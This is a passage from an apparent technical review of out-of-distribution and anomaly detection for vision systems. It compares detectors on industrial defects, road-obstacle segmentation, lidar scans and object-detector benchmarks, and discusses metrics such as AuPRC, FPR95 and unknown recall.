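They add a weighted $G$ to an ordinary familiarity score based on the two nearest training images. This is a combined detector in a fairly strict sense, because the novelty score does not use the stored features of training images. Adding $G$ cut detection errors by up to about 40%. Those error rates used the best threshold for each class, chosen with knowledge of the correct answers, so the gain could be smaller in practice.

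The new score helped with some lookalikes but not others. In tests with one familiar class at a time, accuracy rose from 78% to 91% when the familiar class was "dog" and the unfamiliar images showed wolves, but stayed at 83% for trucks and pickup trucks.

The comparison with older detectors includes a clear case of complementary weaknesses on industrial images. PatchCore compares small patches of an image with stored patches from normal products, while FITYMI compares whole images. The table gives AUROC on MVTec-AD and on the lookalike pairs that include dogs and wolves.

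| Detector | Defects in manufactured products | Lookalike classes |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 99.1% | 67.2% |
| FITYMI | 86.4% | 89.4% |
| Familiarity plus novelty | 89.3% | 91.1% |

A scratch or an ink mark changes a few patches and leaves the rest of the product normal, so a score for the whole image can easily miss it. A wolf, however, has many patches that would look normal on a dog. The combination of familiarity and novelty beats FITYMI on both tests but remains almost ten points behind PatchCore on defects. Sivaprasad and Fritz did not combine PatchCore with a whole-image score, although PatchCore's results suggest that it would be the more useful detector to include for finding small defects.

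## Unfamiliar objects on the road, type by type

A lost tyre on a road, like a scratch on a manufactured part, fills a small area of an otherwise familiar image. A score for the whole image can easily miss it, and even a correct warning would not show where it is. Road-anomaly segmentation therefore scores each pixel.

The network computes a set of logits for each pixel. Scores such as maximum softmax probability and Mahalanobis distance can use these logits, or the features behind them, much as they would for a whole image. This produces a map of unfamiliarity, which a threshold turns into a mask of suspected anomalies. Some methods instead redraw the scene from the predicted labels and compare it with the photograph. Others retrain the network on photographs of unrelated objects so that its probabilities spread out when something unfamiliar appears.

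### Why pixel averages favour large objects

The usual measure for these maps is the area under the precision-recall curve (AuPRC), which some papers call average precision. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags. AuPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. Random scoring gives an AuPRC equal to the share of anomalous pixels in the data, so AuPRC depends on how common anomalies are.

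Pixel measures give large objects most of the weight. Suppose a scene contains a cow that covers 99,000 pixels and a bottle that covers 1,000. A detector that marks only the cow has found 99% of the anomalous pixels but only half of the objects. Object sizes vary even more in the anomaly dataset of Chan and colleagues, from 122 to 883,319 pixels.

Their object-level measure compares each true object $k$ with $\hat K(k)$, the union of all predicted regions that touch it:

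$$\mathrm{sIoU}(k)=\frac{|k\cap\hat K(k)|}{|(k\cup\hat K(k))\setminus A(k)|}$$

$A(k)$ contains the pixels of other true objects. Leaving them out means a detector is not penalised for marking two neighbouring objects as one region. An object counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold, and a predicted region counts as a false alarm if too little of it is truly anomalous. The F1 score combines hits, misses and false alarms, and the benchmark averages it over thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75.

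A detector with a high AuPRC can still miss many objects. Maximised entropy, the best detector in the original comparison, had an AuPRC of 85.5% on the anomaly dataset but missed 115 of the 262 objects at a threshold of 0.5. Maximum softmax probability missed 233.

### Two tracks with different rankings

SegmentMeIfYouCan has two tracks. The anomaly track uses 100 photographs from the web, in which objects foreign to Cityscapes can appear anywhere. The obstacle track uses 327 photographs of items such as stuffed toys and tree stumps on a road, and scores only the road area. Anomalies fill about 14% of the scored pixels on the first track and 0.3% on the second, so a detector's results on the two tracks can be compared by rank but not by AuPRC.

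*OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) collects results for 13 earlier methods. The table combines some of them with two standard scores from the original benchmark.

| Detector | AuPRC, anomaly track | AuPRC, obstacle track |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 20.0% | 20.9% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 28.0% | 15.7% |
| Embedding density (how common a pixel's features are) | 37.5% | 0.8% |
| PEBAL (energy, trained with outliers) | 49.1% | 5.0% |
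| Image resynthesis (redraws the scene) | 52.3% | 37.7% |
| NFlowJS (trained with synthetic outliers) | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Maximised entropy (trained with other objects) | 85.5% | 85.1% |
| Mask2Anomaly (scores whole masks) | 88.7% | 93.2% |
| RbA (flags what no known class claims) | 90.9% | 91.8% |

The gap between PEBAL and NFlowJS is 8 points on the anomaly track and 81 on the obstacle track. Embedding density beats both standard scores on the anomaly track but comes last on the obstacle track.

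Embedding density's main problem is false alarms. At the most lenient threshold, it missed 145 of the 388 obstacles, slightly more than the 136 missed by maximised entropy, but it marked 10,972 false regions, about 34 per photograph, compared with a total of 151 for maximised entropy. Chan and colleagues explain that detectors based on the statistics of Cityscapes perform worse when the surroundings change, and the obstacle track includes gravel, brick and wet asphalt surfaces. On LostAndFound, an older dataset recorded with the same setup as Cityscapes, embedding density reached an AuPRC of 61.7%.

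The relative performance of the newest methods differs little between tracks, unlike that of older methods. RbA leads by 2.2 points on anomalies, and Mask2Anomaly leads by 1.4 on obstacles.

### Animals and vehicles, cracks and motorways

The most useful comparison for selective failure divides the anomaly track by type of object and runs ten detectors on each group. These are seven of them:

| AuPRC | All images | Animals (59 images) | Vehicles (23) | Other objects (11) |
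|---|---|---|---|---|
| Void classifier | 36.6% | 32.2% | 42.3% | 23.1% |
| Embedding density | 37.5% | 43.9% | 30.3% | 24.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 28.9% | 24.8% | 35.2% | 20.1% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 28.0% | 25.2% | 30.2% | 26.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 20.0% | 21.3% | 16.7% | 34.9% |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3% | 51.4% | 57.8% | 40.4% |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5% | 92.2% | 79.0% | 51.6% |

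The void classifier learns an extra class from regions that Cityscapes leaves out of its 19 classes. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network and measures how much its predictions vary.

The void classifier and embedding density have nearly the same average score, but embedding density is 12 points better on animals and the void classifier is 12 points better on vehicles. The gap on vehicles is larger in FPR95, the percentage of normal pixels a method wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. On vehicles, FPR95 is 88.4% for embedding density and 39.2% for the void classifier. On animals, it is 63.2% for embedding density and 66.9% for the void classifier. By object-level F1 score, too, embedding density is better on animals and the void classifier is better on vehicles.

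The training data may explain this in two ways, though nobody has tested either. Cityscapes leaves caravans and trailers out of its 19 classes, so the void classifier could have learned from some unusual vehicles. A rickshaw or a carriage shares many features with ordinary traffic, so a density score would rate it as common.

This evidence has several weaknesses. There are only 23 photographs of vehicles, and they may differ from the animal photographs in scenery as well as in the object. FPR95 also uses a separate threshold for each group, but a car could not set its threshold by object type. An engineer would have little reason to combine these two detectors, because maximised entropy outperforms both on every type.

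A more practical pair appears when Chan and colleagues divide the obstacle track by road surface. Road inpainting erases parts of the road, fills them in from the surroundings and looks for differences. Its strengths are almost the opposite of those of maximised entropy:

| Surface | AuPRC, inpainting | AuPRC, entropy | F1, inpainting | F1, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked road with snow beside it | 21.0% | 77.1% | 18.4% | 42.5% |
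| Dark asphalt with leaves | 77.0% | 96.9% | 47.2% | 71.9% |
| Grey asphalt | 93.5% | 94.8% | 79.8% | 70.2% |
| Motorway | 83.1% | 64.3% | 78.1% | 35.1% |
| Snowstorm | 55.3% | 30.5% | 35.0% | 17.5% |

Cracks and leaves are hard to fill in correctly, so they probably cause false alarms for the inpainting method. On a smooth motorway that problem disappears, and the method finds obstacles much better than maximised entropy does. Both detectors work well on at least some surfaces, so they are better candidates for combining than the void classifier and embedding density. But their weaknesses depend on the background, so sorting test obstacles only by type could hide them.

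### Umbrellas, crutches and crows

*Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval of Out of Distribution* (Maag, Chan and colleagues, 2022) presents two datasets with finer object types. Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS) has 20 real videos in which a camera approaches objects on a street, with 1,129 labelled frames and 13 object types. CARLA-WildLife (CWL) has 26 videos from a driving simulator, with 18 object types.

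The detector was maximised entropy, followed by a small classifier that discards probable false alarms.

| Object | Dataset | AuPRC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | SOS | 87.2% | 30.8% |
| Rubbish bin | SOS | 86.5% | 32.8% |
| Box | SOS | 55.9% | 39.2% |
| Bottle | SOS | 3.1% | 25.9% |
| Crutch | SOS | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Pig | CWL | 67.2% | 20.5% |
| Dog | CWL | 49.4% | 29.4% |
| Wolf | CWL | 23.3% | 17.4% |
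| Fox | CWL | 8.9% | 7.5% |
| Crow | CWL | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Folded cartons | CWL | 1.9% | 1.1% |

The detector worked well on boxes and umbrellas but barely detected flat or narrow objects such as crutches and folded cartons. Results for animals ranged from good to very poor, a difference that a single "animals" category would have hidden. The tracking software followed all five dogs for most of their time on screen but lost all four crows.

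These tables cover only one method, so they show which objects were hard to detect but not whether the difficulty is specific to that method. Another detector might do just as badly on the same crutch. The samples are also small. SOS has 26 tracked objects across 13 types, an average of two per type.

The AuPRC for bottles is low partly because a bottle covers so few pixels that even a small number of false alarms outweighs it, but the F1 score for bottles is not far below the one for umbrellas. The F1 scores are unstable, though. The score for boxes fell from 39.2% to 14.0% when the false-alarm filter was trained on the simulated videos instead of the real ones.

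Detection also depends on distance. On the real videos, AuPRC fell from 82.5% within 4 metres to 24.3% between 16 and 20 metres. In the simulator, the closest objects were also hard to detect: the F1 score was 7.7% within 4 metres and 50.6% between 4 and 8 metres. Maag and colleagues attribute the low score to objects that were only partly visible.

### Debris, barriers and animals in lidar scans

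Many self-driving cars also carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. In *UOD*, Choi, Um and Jeong (2024) trained object detectors on lidar scans from KITTI, a driving dataset, using only cars, pedestrians and cyclists. They then pasted five kinds of object from another dataset, nuScenes, into KITTI scenes.

The experiment measured recall and FPR95. Recall is the share of pasted objects that at least one of up to 500 boxes overlapped sufficiently, which for the figures below means an overlap of 0.25. The experiment then used an energy score to rate how unfamiliar each object was. FPR95 presumably measures how often unfamiliar objects were accepted as familiar, since Choi and colleagues follow image classification conventions.

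| Pasted object | Recall: SECOND | PointPillars | PartA2 | FPR95: SECOND | PointPillars | PartA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debris | 11.4% | 17.6% | 15.9% | 65.7% | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| Pushable or pullable objects | 16.3% | 17.2% | 13.3% | 55.2% | 64.4% | 81.7% |
| Traffic barriers | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 59.4% | 64.9% | 68.2% |
| Traffic cones | 20.7% | 17.8% | 8.7% | 63.5% | 69.9% | 87.1% |
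| Animals | 2.1% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 61.4% | 67.6% | 66.9% |

All three object detectors had trouble boxing barriers and animals, so the difficulty comes from the type of object rather than from one model. When a box needed an overlap of only 0.10 to count as a match, recall for barriers rose to between 18% and 29%. The models therefore often put a box near a barrier but gave it the wrong size or position.

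How well the energy score flags each type of object depends on the detection model. Pushable objects were the easiest type to flag with SECOND and PointPillars but the second-hardest with PartA2. SECOND and PartA2 had almost identical AUROCs on KITTI's own miscellaneous objects (85.5% and 85.6%), but on the pasted pushable objects SECOND reached 91.4% and PartA2 only 60.7%. The scoring formula was the same in every case, so the difference came from the underlying model, as with the gramophones that Mahalanobis failed to flag on one network but flagged on another.

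Two details of the method make the results less certain. If no box touched an object, Choi and colleagues used the score of the nearest unmatched box, which might surround something else. The pasted points came from a scanner with 32 laser beams, while KITTI's had 64, so a cone may be unfamiliar partly because its points are sparser than KITTI's.

Training with pasted indoor furniture and other additions improved results on all five types. For SECOND, recall on barriers rose from 1.6% to 22.8% and FPR95 fell from 59.4% to 21.8%. Adding a second score to the original model could not have produced as large a gain on barriers, because a score only applies to boxes the model has already predicted.

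### Confident mistakes about real objects in lidar

For *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) drove past real chairs, ladders, buckets and stuffed animals, so no objects had to be pasted in. Nearly all the objects had been placed on the road for the purpose. The car carried eight cameras and a 128-beam lidar, and the dataset has 70 sequences with anomalies.

Five methods adapted from camera images to lidar points all did badly on the test set. A deep ensemble of three networks had the highest AuPRC, 5.2%, followed by a void classifier at 3.9%. RbA, which leads the camera anomaly track with 90.9%, reached 0.8%.

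Much of that drop comes from the rarity of anomalous points. A scan has around 100,000 points, of which perhaps a few dozen belong to an anomaly, so scoring points at random would give an AuPRC far below 1%. This rarity does not lower AUROC, but RbA's AUROC was still only 66.4%. Its FPR95, which measures false alarms, was 100%.

The networks often confidently labelled anomalies as known objects. In one example, the network labelled a chair on the road "other vehicle", and the largest logit indicated little uncertainty. Nekrasov and colleagues suggest that such mistakes are more likely when unfamiliar objects appear in familiar surroundings. The deep ensemble did better because its members sometimes gave different labels to an object that each classified confidently.

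The best method depends on the metric. The largest-logit method correctly outlined 26.1% of the objects, compared with 16.7% for the ensemble. But it produced so many false objects that its combined quality score was 1.8%, compared with 8.8% for the ensemble.

Nekrasov and colleagues also compared the five methods by distance. The methods ranked in the same order in each ten-metre band up to 40 metres, with the ensemble first and Monte Carlo dropout last. The ensemble's AuPRC fell from 8.5% at 10 to 20 metres to 0.4% at 30 to 40 metres. All five methods did worse as distance increased, and switching from the ensemble to another of them for distant objects would not have helped. Figures by object size are available only for the ensemble, which scored 14.4% on large objects and 2.5% on small ones.

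### A benchmark of weather and attacks

A 2026 benchmark of nine detectors on simulated and real driving images seems to favour a single type, those based on distance in feature space. These had the highest and steadiest performance in every condition, though density detectors came close. Reconstruction detectors and detectors that use generative adversarial networks were less consistent.

The benchmark's unfamiliar images came from three artificial weather changes and four adversarial attacks, which alter pixels to mislead a model. None of these puts a new kind of object on the road, so the benchmark cannot show whether a distance-based detector would catch a crutch as reliably as an umbrella.

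A detector succeeds on the weather tests by flagging rain or fog, but on the obstacle track it has to ignore a wet or cracked road and flag only the object lying there. A score that reacts strongly to changes in appearance can therefore do well on one and badly on the other. Mahalanobis had an AuPRC of 84.7% on grey asphalt in SegmentMeIfYouCan but only 13.9% where the sun reflected off a wet road.

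A car may need both kinds of warning. If so, the 2026 results support using a distance-based detector to monitor general conditions, but they give no reason to leave out another detector for objects.

### What road systems gained and lost by merging signals

SynBoost, one of the detectors in SegmentMeIfYouCan, already combines several signals. It compares the photograph with a redrawn version, as image resynthesis does, and adds two maps of the classifier's uncertainty. On obstacles, it raised AuPRC from image resynthesis's 37.2% to 70.3%. On anomalies, AuPRC rose only from 52.3% to 56.4%, and the false-alarm rate at 95% recall increased from 25.9% to 61.9%.

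The small gain on anomalies came from animals and other objects, where AuPRC rose by about three points for each type. AuPRC did not change on vehicles. However, SynBoost also uses a stronger segmentation network and extra training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of merging.

Gao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road*, tested a weighted sum more directly. Their system, MMRAS+, first mixes a network's logits $m$ with logits derived from text descriptions of the known classes, giving new logits $l$. It then adds two scores:

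$$u=w\,(1-\max_c l_c)+(1-w)\,(1-\max_c m_c)$$

On RoadAnomaly, an older set of 60 images, the text raised AuPRC from 79.74% to 82.48%. The weighted sum raised it further, to 82.65%, and left the false-alarm rate unchanged. On both SegmentMeIfYouCan validation sets, MMRAS+ had exactly the same results as the largest logit alone.

The small gain is unsurprising because the two scores are nearly the same. Both take the largest logit from the same network, and $l$ already contains $m$. Where the text has no influence, $l$ equals $m$, so adding them changes nothing.

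Results on the Fishyscapes road datasets were mixed. Compared with the largest logit, the full system cut the false-alarm rate from 81.5% to 58.5% on one dataset and from 35.3% to 25.1% on the other, but the original Mask2Anomaly score had a rate of only 21.8% on the second. Gao and colleagues also used $w=0.9$ there and $w=0.7$ elsewhere, and an engineer could not choose $w$ for each new road.

OoDDINO combines a pixel detector with Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text prompts. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues used the boxes from Grounding DINO as a hard filter, treating every pixel outside a box as normal. With this filter, the AuPRC of RPL, a pixel detector trained to recognise anomalies, fell from 71.6% to 63.3% on RoadAnomaly, and its false-alarm rate at 95% recall rose from 17.7% to 28.5%.

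A filter that only removes alarms can raise this rate because the threshold has to change. Suppose the filter discards 3% of the anomalous pixels. The detector must then catch about 98% of the remaining ones to reach 95% overall, which requires a lower threshold and flags more normal pixels. The loss was worse on the obstacle data, where AuPRC fell from 96.9% to 77.1%.

OoDDINO's final design uses the boxes more cautiously. A small network sets one threshold inside the boxes and another outside, so a strong pixel score can still raise an alarm where there is no box. Grounding DINO also receives three maps from the segmentation network, one showing that network's labels and two showing different kinds of uncertainty. With these changes, AuPRC on RoadAnomaly rose to 87.1%, and the false-alarm rate fell to 4.8%.

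The benefit depended on the pixel detector and the track:

| Pixel detector and track | AuPRC alone | AuPRC with OoDDINO | F1 alone | F1 with OoDDINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPL, anomalies | 83.4% | 87.3% | 30.1% | 56.1% |
| RPL, obstacles | 85.9% | 94.1% | 56.6% | 86.5% |
| RbA, anomalies | 90.9% | 85.6% | 46.8% | 54.9% |
| RbA, obstacles | 91.8% | 94.5% | 60.9% | 89.9% |

After the merger, RbA's AuPRC on the anomaly track fell by more than five points, although its F1 rose. The false-alarm rate fell from 11.6% to 7.7%, but the masks covered the objects less well. Whether the merger helped in this case depends on whether a car needs the detected regions to be clean or to cover the whole object.

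Merging more signals improved scores for small and large objects by about the same amount, so small objects remained harder to detect. On RoadAnomaly, the best version of Grounding DINO with one extra map scored 0.445 for small objects and 0.840 for large ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The version with all three maps scored 0.495 and 0.900. The similar gains are what one would expect if small objects are hard for all the signals.

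Cameras and lidar differ more than two scores from one network do. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) starts with a lidar detector and supplies each occupied patch of ground with information from all eight STU cameras. The system adds a correction to each lidar feature vector, at most 10% as long as the original vector.

On the STU validation set, this raised AuPRC from 30.0% to 35.7% and lowered the false-alarm rate at 95% recall from 12.9% to 10.6%. Results improved on 16 of the 19 sequences. Zhang and colleagues did not break down the results by object type, so the gain could come from one kind of debris or from many.

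Less than half of the gain came from the cameras. A control system with the same extra layers but no images reached 33.0%. When the full system received photographs from a different part of the same drive, it still scored 35.0%. With all cameras blacked out, it stayed at least six points above LIDO, the published lidar detector it is based on, which scored 27.5%. The system evidently depends little on the cameras, which makes it robust but also limits how many lidar blind spots the cameras could fill.

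Without the limit on the correction, AuPRC fell to 18.4%, well below that of the lidar detector alone, and the false-alarm rate rose to 77.8%. AuPRC was 31.9% with a limit of 5% and 34.5% with a limit of 20%.

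## Unfamiliar objects that an object detector never marks

OOD detectors attached to an object detector usually score only the boxes it draws, whereas a road-anomaly map scores every pixel. When an image contains an object outside the object detector's classes, the object detector may draw a box and give it a known name, such as "horse" for a zebra, or it may draw no box at all. An OOD detector can flag the wrong name, but if there is no box, neither it nor any other OOD detector that relies on the same boxes has anything to score.

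### Eight kinds of object

Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) set out the possible cases for lidar in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*. They call an object foreground if it belongs to a class the model should find, such as cars or pedestrians, and background otherwise. Objects of either kind may be familiar from training or unfamiliar, and the detector may or may not draw a box around them. The examples in the table are theirs, except for the ordinary cars and the ladder.

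| Object | Gets a box | Gets no box |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar foreground | An ordinary car | An ordinary car that the model overlooks |
| Unfamiliar foreground | A cyclist with a dog on his back | A person in a costume |
| Familiar background | A traffic cone labelled "pedestrian" | A bush |
| Unfamiliar background | A bike rack labelled "pedestrian" | A ladder lying in the lane |

Huang and colleagues tested OOD detectors only on objects that the object detector had drawn a box around. They left cases such as a person in a costume to research on missed detections, and argued that unboxed background objects do not affect the systems that use the model's output. That is reasonable for a bush, but a car has to avoid a ladder, which counts as background only because the list of classes does not include ladders.

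The test used KITTI scans with inserted objects, and kept only the inserted objects that the PointPillars object detector drew a box around with a confidence above 0.3. The table gives the AUROC of three scores, averaged over three runs. The density score comes from a model fitted to the network's features.

| Inserted objects | Maximum softmax probability | Density of features | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
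| Simulated objects | 96.0% | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| KITTI's "ignored" objects | 95.6% | 85.8% | 86.3% |
| Signs, bike racks and plants taken for pedestrians | 82.8% | 91.7% | 72.5% |
| Unusual vehicles from the Waymo dataset | 83.2% | 85.4% | 88.3% |
| All | 90.0% | 90.3% | 83.8% |

Maximum softmax probability and density are almost tied overall, but density is about nine points better on the signs, bike racks and plants, and maximum softmax probability is about ten points better on the "ignored" objects. Mahalanobis is the weakest of the three overall but the best on unusual vehicles. Huang and colleagues suggest that a system may need several scores. Their results support this only for boxed objects, because the test excluded all others.

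The limit on any such combination is simple to write down:

$$P(\text{flagged})=P(\text{boxed})\times P(\text{flagged}\mid\text{boxed})\le P(\text{boxed})$$

If an object detector boxes 30% of the unfamiliar objects it meets, no set of scores on those boxes can flag more than 30%.

### Camels without a box

Most studies of OOD detection for object detectors use one benchmark, introduced with a training method called VOS. The object detector learns either the 20 everyday classes of PASCAL-VOC or the road users and signs of BDD100K, a driving dataset. Researchers run it on pictures from COCO and OpenImages that are supposed to contain none of its classes. Every box it draws in those pictures therefore counts as a mistake, and the benchmark measures how well a score separates these boxes from boxes on familiar pictures.

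Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, point out that this test ignores objects that the object detector draws no box around. In one picture, the detector missed the camels and drew a box labelled "car" elsewhere, and an OOD score gets full credit for flagging that false car. Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, drew no box at all in 27% to 59% of the unfamiliar pictures, depending on the datasets. For BDD100K and OpenImages, the published AUROC figures are based on only about 40% of the pictures.

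Their benchmark has 7,767 pictures. They first removed pictures with known objects, using the labels and then checking by hand. For models trained on PASCAL-VOC, they put a picture in the "near" set if it contained something similar to a known class, such as a zebra (horse), a leopard (cat), a laptop (television) or a bed (couch). The rest went into the "far" set. They then added new pictures to both. The pictures for BDD100K became the "farther" set because, measured with a separate vision model called CLIP, they were farther from the driving scenes than the near and far sets were from PASCAL-VOC.

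They also borrowed measures from open-set detection, a field that tries to find unknown objects directly. Unknown recall is the share of labelled unknown objects that the system boxes and flags as unknown. The normalised open-set error is the share that it boxes but assigns to a known class. A box counts only if its overlap with the object, divided by the area the two cover together, is at least 0.5. The remaining objects have either no box or one that overlaps too little.

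The two shares add up to the proportion of unknown objects with a usable box. This sum should hardly depend on the OOD score, since scoring does not add boxes. With Faster R-CNN on the near COCO pictures, it lies between 40% and 45% for every score. The table gives the highest sum for each object detector.

| Unknown objects from | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | 45% | 47% | 24% |
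| OpenImages, near | 35% | 36% | 32% |
| COCO, far | 21% | 26% | 8% |
| OpenImages, far | 13% | 18% | 16% |
| COCO, farther | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| OpenImages, farther | 4% | 5% | 21% |

An unknown object is easier to find when it resembles a known class. All three object detectors box far-OOD objects at most about half as often as near-OOD ones. In image classification, by contrast, near-OOD images are usually the harder ones. A likely reason is that training teaches the model to box its own classes and treat everything else as background, so learning to box horses also helps it box a zebra.

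The farther sets are harder to interpret. Montoya and colleagues conclude from their averages that objects in these sets are the hardest to find, but RT-DETR boxes them more often than it boxes far objects. The training data also differs, since only the farther sets use models trained on driving scenes. RT-DETR was pretrained on COCO, so zebras and bears were not entirely new to it.

Near objects are also mislabelled more often, because more of them get a box. GEN, a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities, flagged 65% of the objects that Faster R-CNN boxed in the near COCO set, 56% in the far set and 60% in the farther set. Here, an object's resemblance to the known classes affected whether it got a box much more than whether GEN then flagged it.

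### A high AUROC with few objects found

The ranking of OOD scores depends on the measure and on the object detector. These are results for the near COCO pictures, where "found" means unknown recall and "misnamed" means the normalised open-set error:

| Score | Faster R-CNN: AUROC | Found | Misnamed | RT-DETR: AUROC | Found | Misnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 87.4% | 26.1% | 14.3% | 74.9% | 0.0% | 23.8% |
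| Energy | 86.5% | 24.8% | 16.0% | 68.1% | 0.0% | 23.8% |
| ReAct | 85.1% | 10.8% | 33.3% | 66.3% | 0.0% | 23.8% |
| ViM | 75.7% | 6.3% | 38.3% | 96.8% | 19.6% | 4.2% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 73.8% | 10.2% | 33.5% | 94.2% | 20.8% | 2.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.8% | 0.2% | 44.6% | 96.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |

On Faster R-CNN, ReAct's AUROC is only 1.4 points below energy's, but ReAct finds less than half as many unknown objects. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a working system has to use a single threshold, set here to pass 95% of familiar boxes. ReAct has the highest precision of the six methods, with 86.5% of its flagged boxes matching a labelled unknown object. Mahalanobis has a precision of 85.7%, even though it finds almost no unknown objects.

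On RT-DETR, the order is nearly reversed. Mahalanobis flags almost every unknown object that has a box, so adding another score could raise its recall by only about one percentage point. The combination would still miss about three quarters of the unknown objects.

The gap between the measures can be even wider. With RT-DETR trained on BDD100K, Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 99.7% on the OpenImages pictures but found only 14.9% of the labelled unknown objects.

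These open-set measures need complete labels, because they count a false alarm when the system correctly flags an unknown object that was never labelled. Montoya and colleagues therefore keep AUROC alongside them. They also suggest lowering the object detector's confidence threshold, which engineers usually choose for accuracy on familiar classes. More boxes would then reach the OOD scores, including more boxes that contain no object.

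### Known objects in the unfamiliar pictures

The VOS benchmark works only if its unfamiliar pictures contain no known objects. Montoya and colleagues found 106 pictures with people or parts of people and 142 with dining tables, both of which are PASCAL-VOC classes. The tables were easy to overlook because the labels often named only the spoons, glasses and food on them.

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, used a separate model that recognises more than 500 classes to look for known objects in OpenImages. Only 104 of the 1,852 pictures (5.6%) contained one. But those objects accounted for 12.8% of all boxes from the PASCAL-VOC model and 13.8% from the BDD100K model, because object detectors are good at boxing the classes they were trained on.

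As with the contaminated test sets for image classifiers, correctly accepting a known object in one of these pictures counts as an error for the OOD score. He et al. found that contamination inflated FPR95 (here the share of supposedly unfamiliar boxes accepted as familiar) by 9.85% for PASCAL-VOC and 5.58% for BDD100K. They do not say whether these are relative increases or percentage points.

Conversely, some of the familiar pictures contain unknown objects, such as a penguin or a camel. By the same kind of estimate, this is true of 16.5% of the BDD100K test pictures and 8.7% of the PASCAL-VOC ones. If the model boxes the camel as a horse and the OOD score flags it, the benchmark counts a false alarm on a familiar object. Engineers then have to loosen the threshold to keep 95% of the "familiar" boxes, which lets more unknown objects pass.

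He and colleagues also removed odd-looking known objects, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. The miss rate of nearest neighbours then fell from 53.8% to 44.7%, while that of energy stayed near 93%. This comparison favours nearest neighbours because the researchers used a distance-based method to pick out the odd objects. A deployed system will also encounter such objects, so 53.8% is the more realistic figure for nearest neighbours.

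An object's box can make its score misleading, even when the label is correct. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows that scores for familiar objects change with the size of the box and with whether it touches the edge of the picture. Its method, PLUM, compares each box only with familiar boxes that are similar in both respects. In a constructed example, comparing small and large boxes separately raised AUROC from 71% to 92%. PLUM reaches 91.5% to 97.5% on the VOS benchmark, and it gave a very low familiarity score to a giraffe that the object detector had called a horse with 96% confidence. But PLUM also cannot score an object that the detector has not boxed.

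### Training a class called "unknown"

One way to reduce wrong names is to train the object detector to treat unfamiliar objects as background. He and colleagues did this with about 2,000 pictures of things that resemble the known classes. For the BDD100K model, the number of boxes on two new sets of unfamiliar pictures fell from 1,349 to 281, and adding a nearest-neighbour score cut it to 161. They describe the total drop as an 88% reduction in hallucinations. Removing these boxes prevents a car from braking for a pedestrian who isn't there. But a model that drew no boxes at all would score perfectly on this measure, and the detector may now draw no box around a ladder in the lane that it would previously have misnamed.

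In *UNCOVER*, Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024) instead teach the model to draw boxes around unfamiliar objects. They added an "unknown" class to YOLOX, a fast object detector, and trained it on driving scenes mixed with pictures from COCO or LVIS, a dataset with many more object classes. Objects in those pictures outside the driving classes served as examples of "unknown".

They also added an occupancy score, which estimates how much of a predicted box $b$ is covered by any labelled objects $g_i$:

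$$t=\frac{|b\cap\bigcup_i g_i|}{|b|}$$

A box drawn loosely around part of a crowd may match no single person well but still have high occupancy. UNCOVER keeps boxes that the model would normally discard for low confidence, labelling them "unknown", if their occupancy is high enough. This can recover missing boxes, which a score applied afterwards cannot do.

The table compares UNCOVER, trained on Cityscapes and LVIS, with two object detectors that accept text prompts. Schmarje and colleagues prompted those two with more than 50 names of objects that might appear on a road. The figures are recall with up to 100 "unknown" boxes per picture, which is far too many for a car to brake for each one.

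| Unknown objects | UNCOVER | Grounding DINO | YOLO-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins, bags, trailers and others in Cityscapes | 15.7% | 30.5% | 12.2% |
| Traffic signs and lights in BDD100K | 39.4% | 78.4% | 29.2% |
| Lost cargo in Fishyscapes | 58.6% | 74.0% | 33.7% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies | 93.8% | 100% | 100% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles | 77.8% | 93.3% | 62.2% |
| Pictures per second | 26 | 6 | 31 |

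UNCOVER still misses five of every six unknown objects in Cityscapes, many of them small or partly hidden. Its high recall on anomalies comes from a tiny sample, since every published recall on that set is a multiple of 6.25%, which suggests it has only 16 objects. Grounding DINO finds more unknown objects on every set but is too slow for a car.

The "unknown" class helped more with lost cargo, and the occupancy score helped more on Cityscapes. On lost cargo, recall fell from 58.6% to 48.1% without the class and to 55.8% without the score. On Cityscapes, it fell from 15.7% to 13.6% without the class and to 8.4% without the score. Accuracy on the known classes stayed almost the same as YOLOX's.

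UNCOVER is most likely to miss objects unlike anything in the added pictures. Schmarje and colleagues concede that the "unknown" class will overfit to the classes in COCO and LVIS, and they added the occupancy score partly for that reason. Some of the test objects were not new to the system, since COCO includes traffic lights. Adding COCO instead of LVIS lowered recall on lost cargo from 58.6% to 49.7% but raised recall on obstacles from 77.8% to 82.2%.

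The model also draws boxes around shadows and road markings. Schmarje and colleagues remove some of these boxes with a filter that uses depth measurements to reject flat surfaces. On lost cargo, the filter cut UNCOVER's false alarms by a quarter without lowering recall. It could still reject a real object that lies flat on the road, such as a folded carton, which pixel-based detectors also have trouble detecting.

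### Comparing the object detector with a second network

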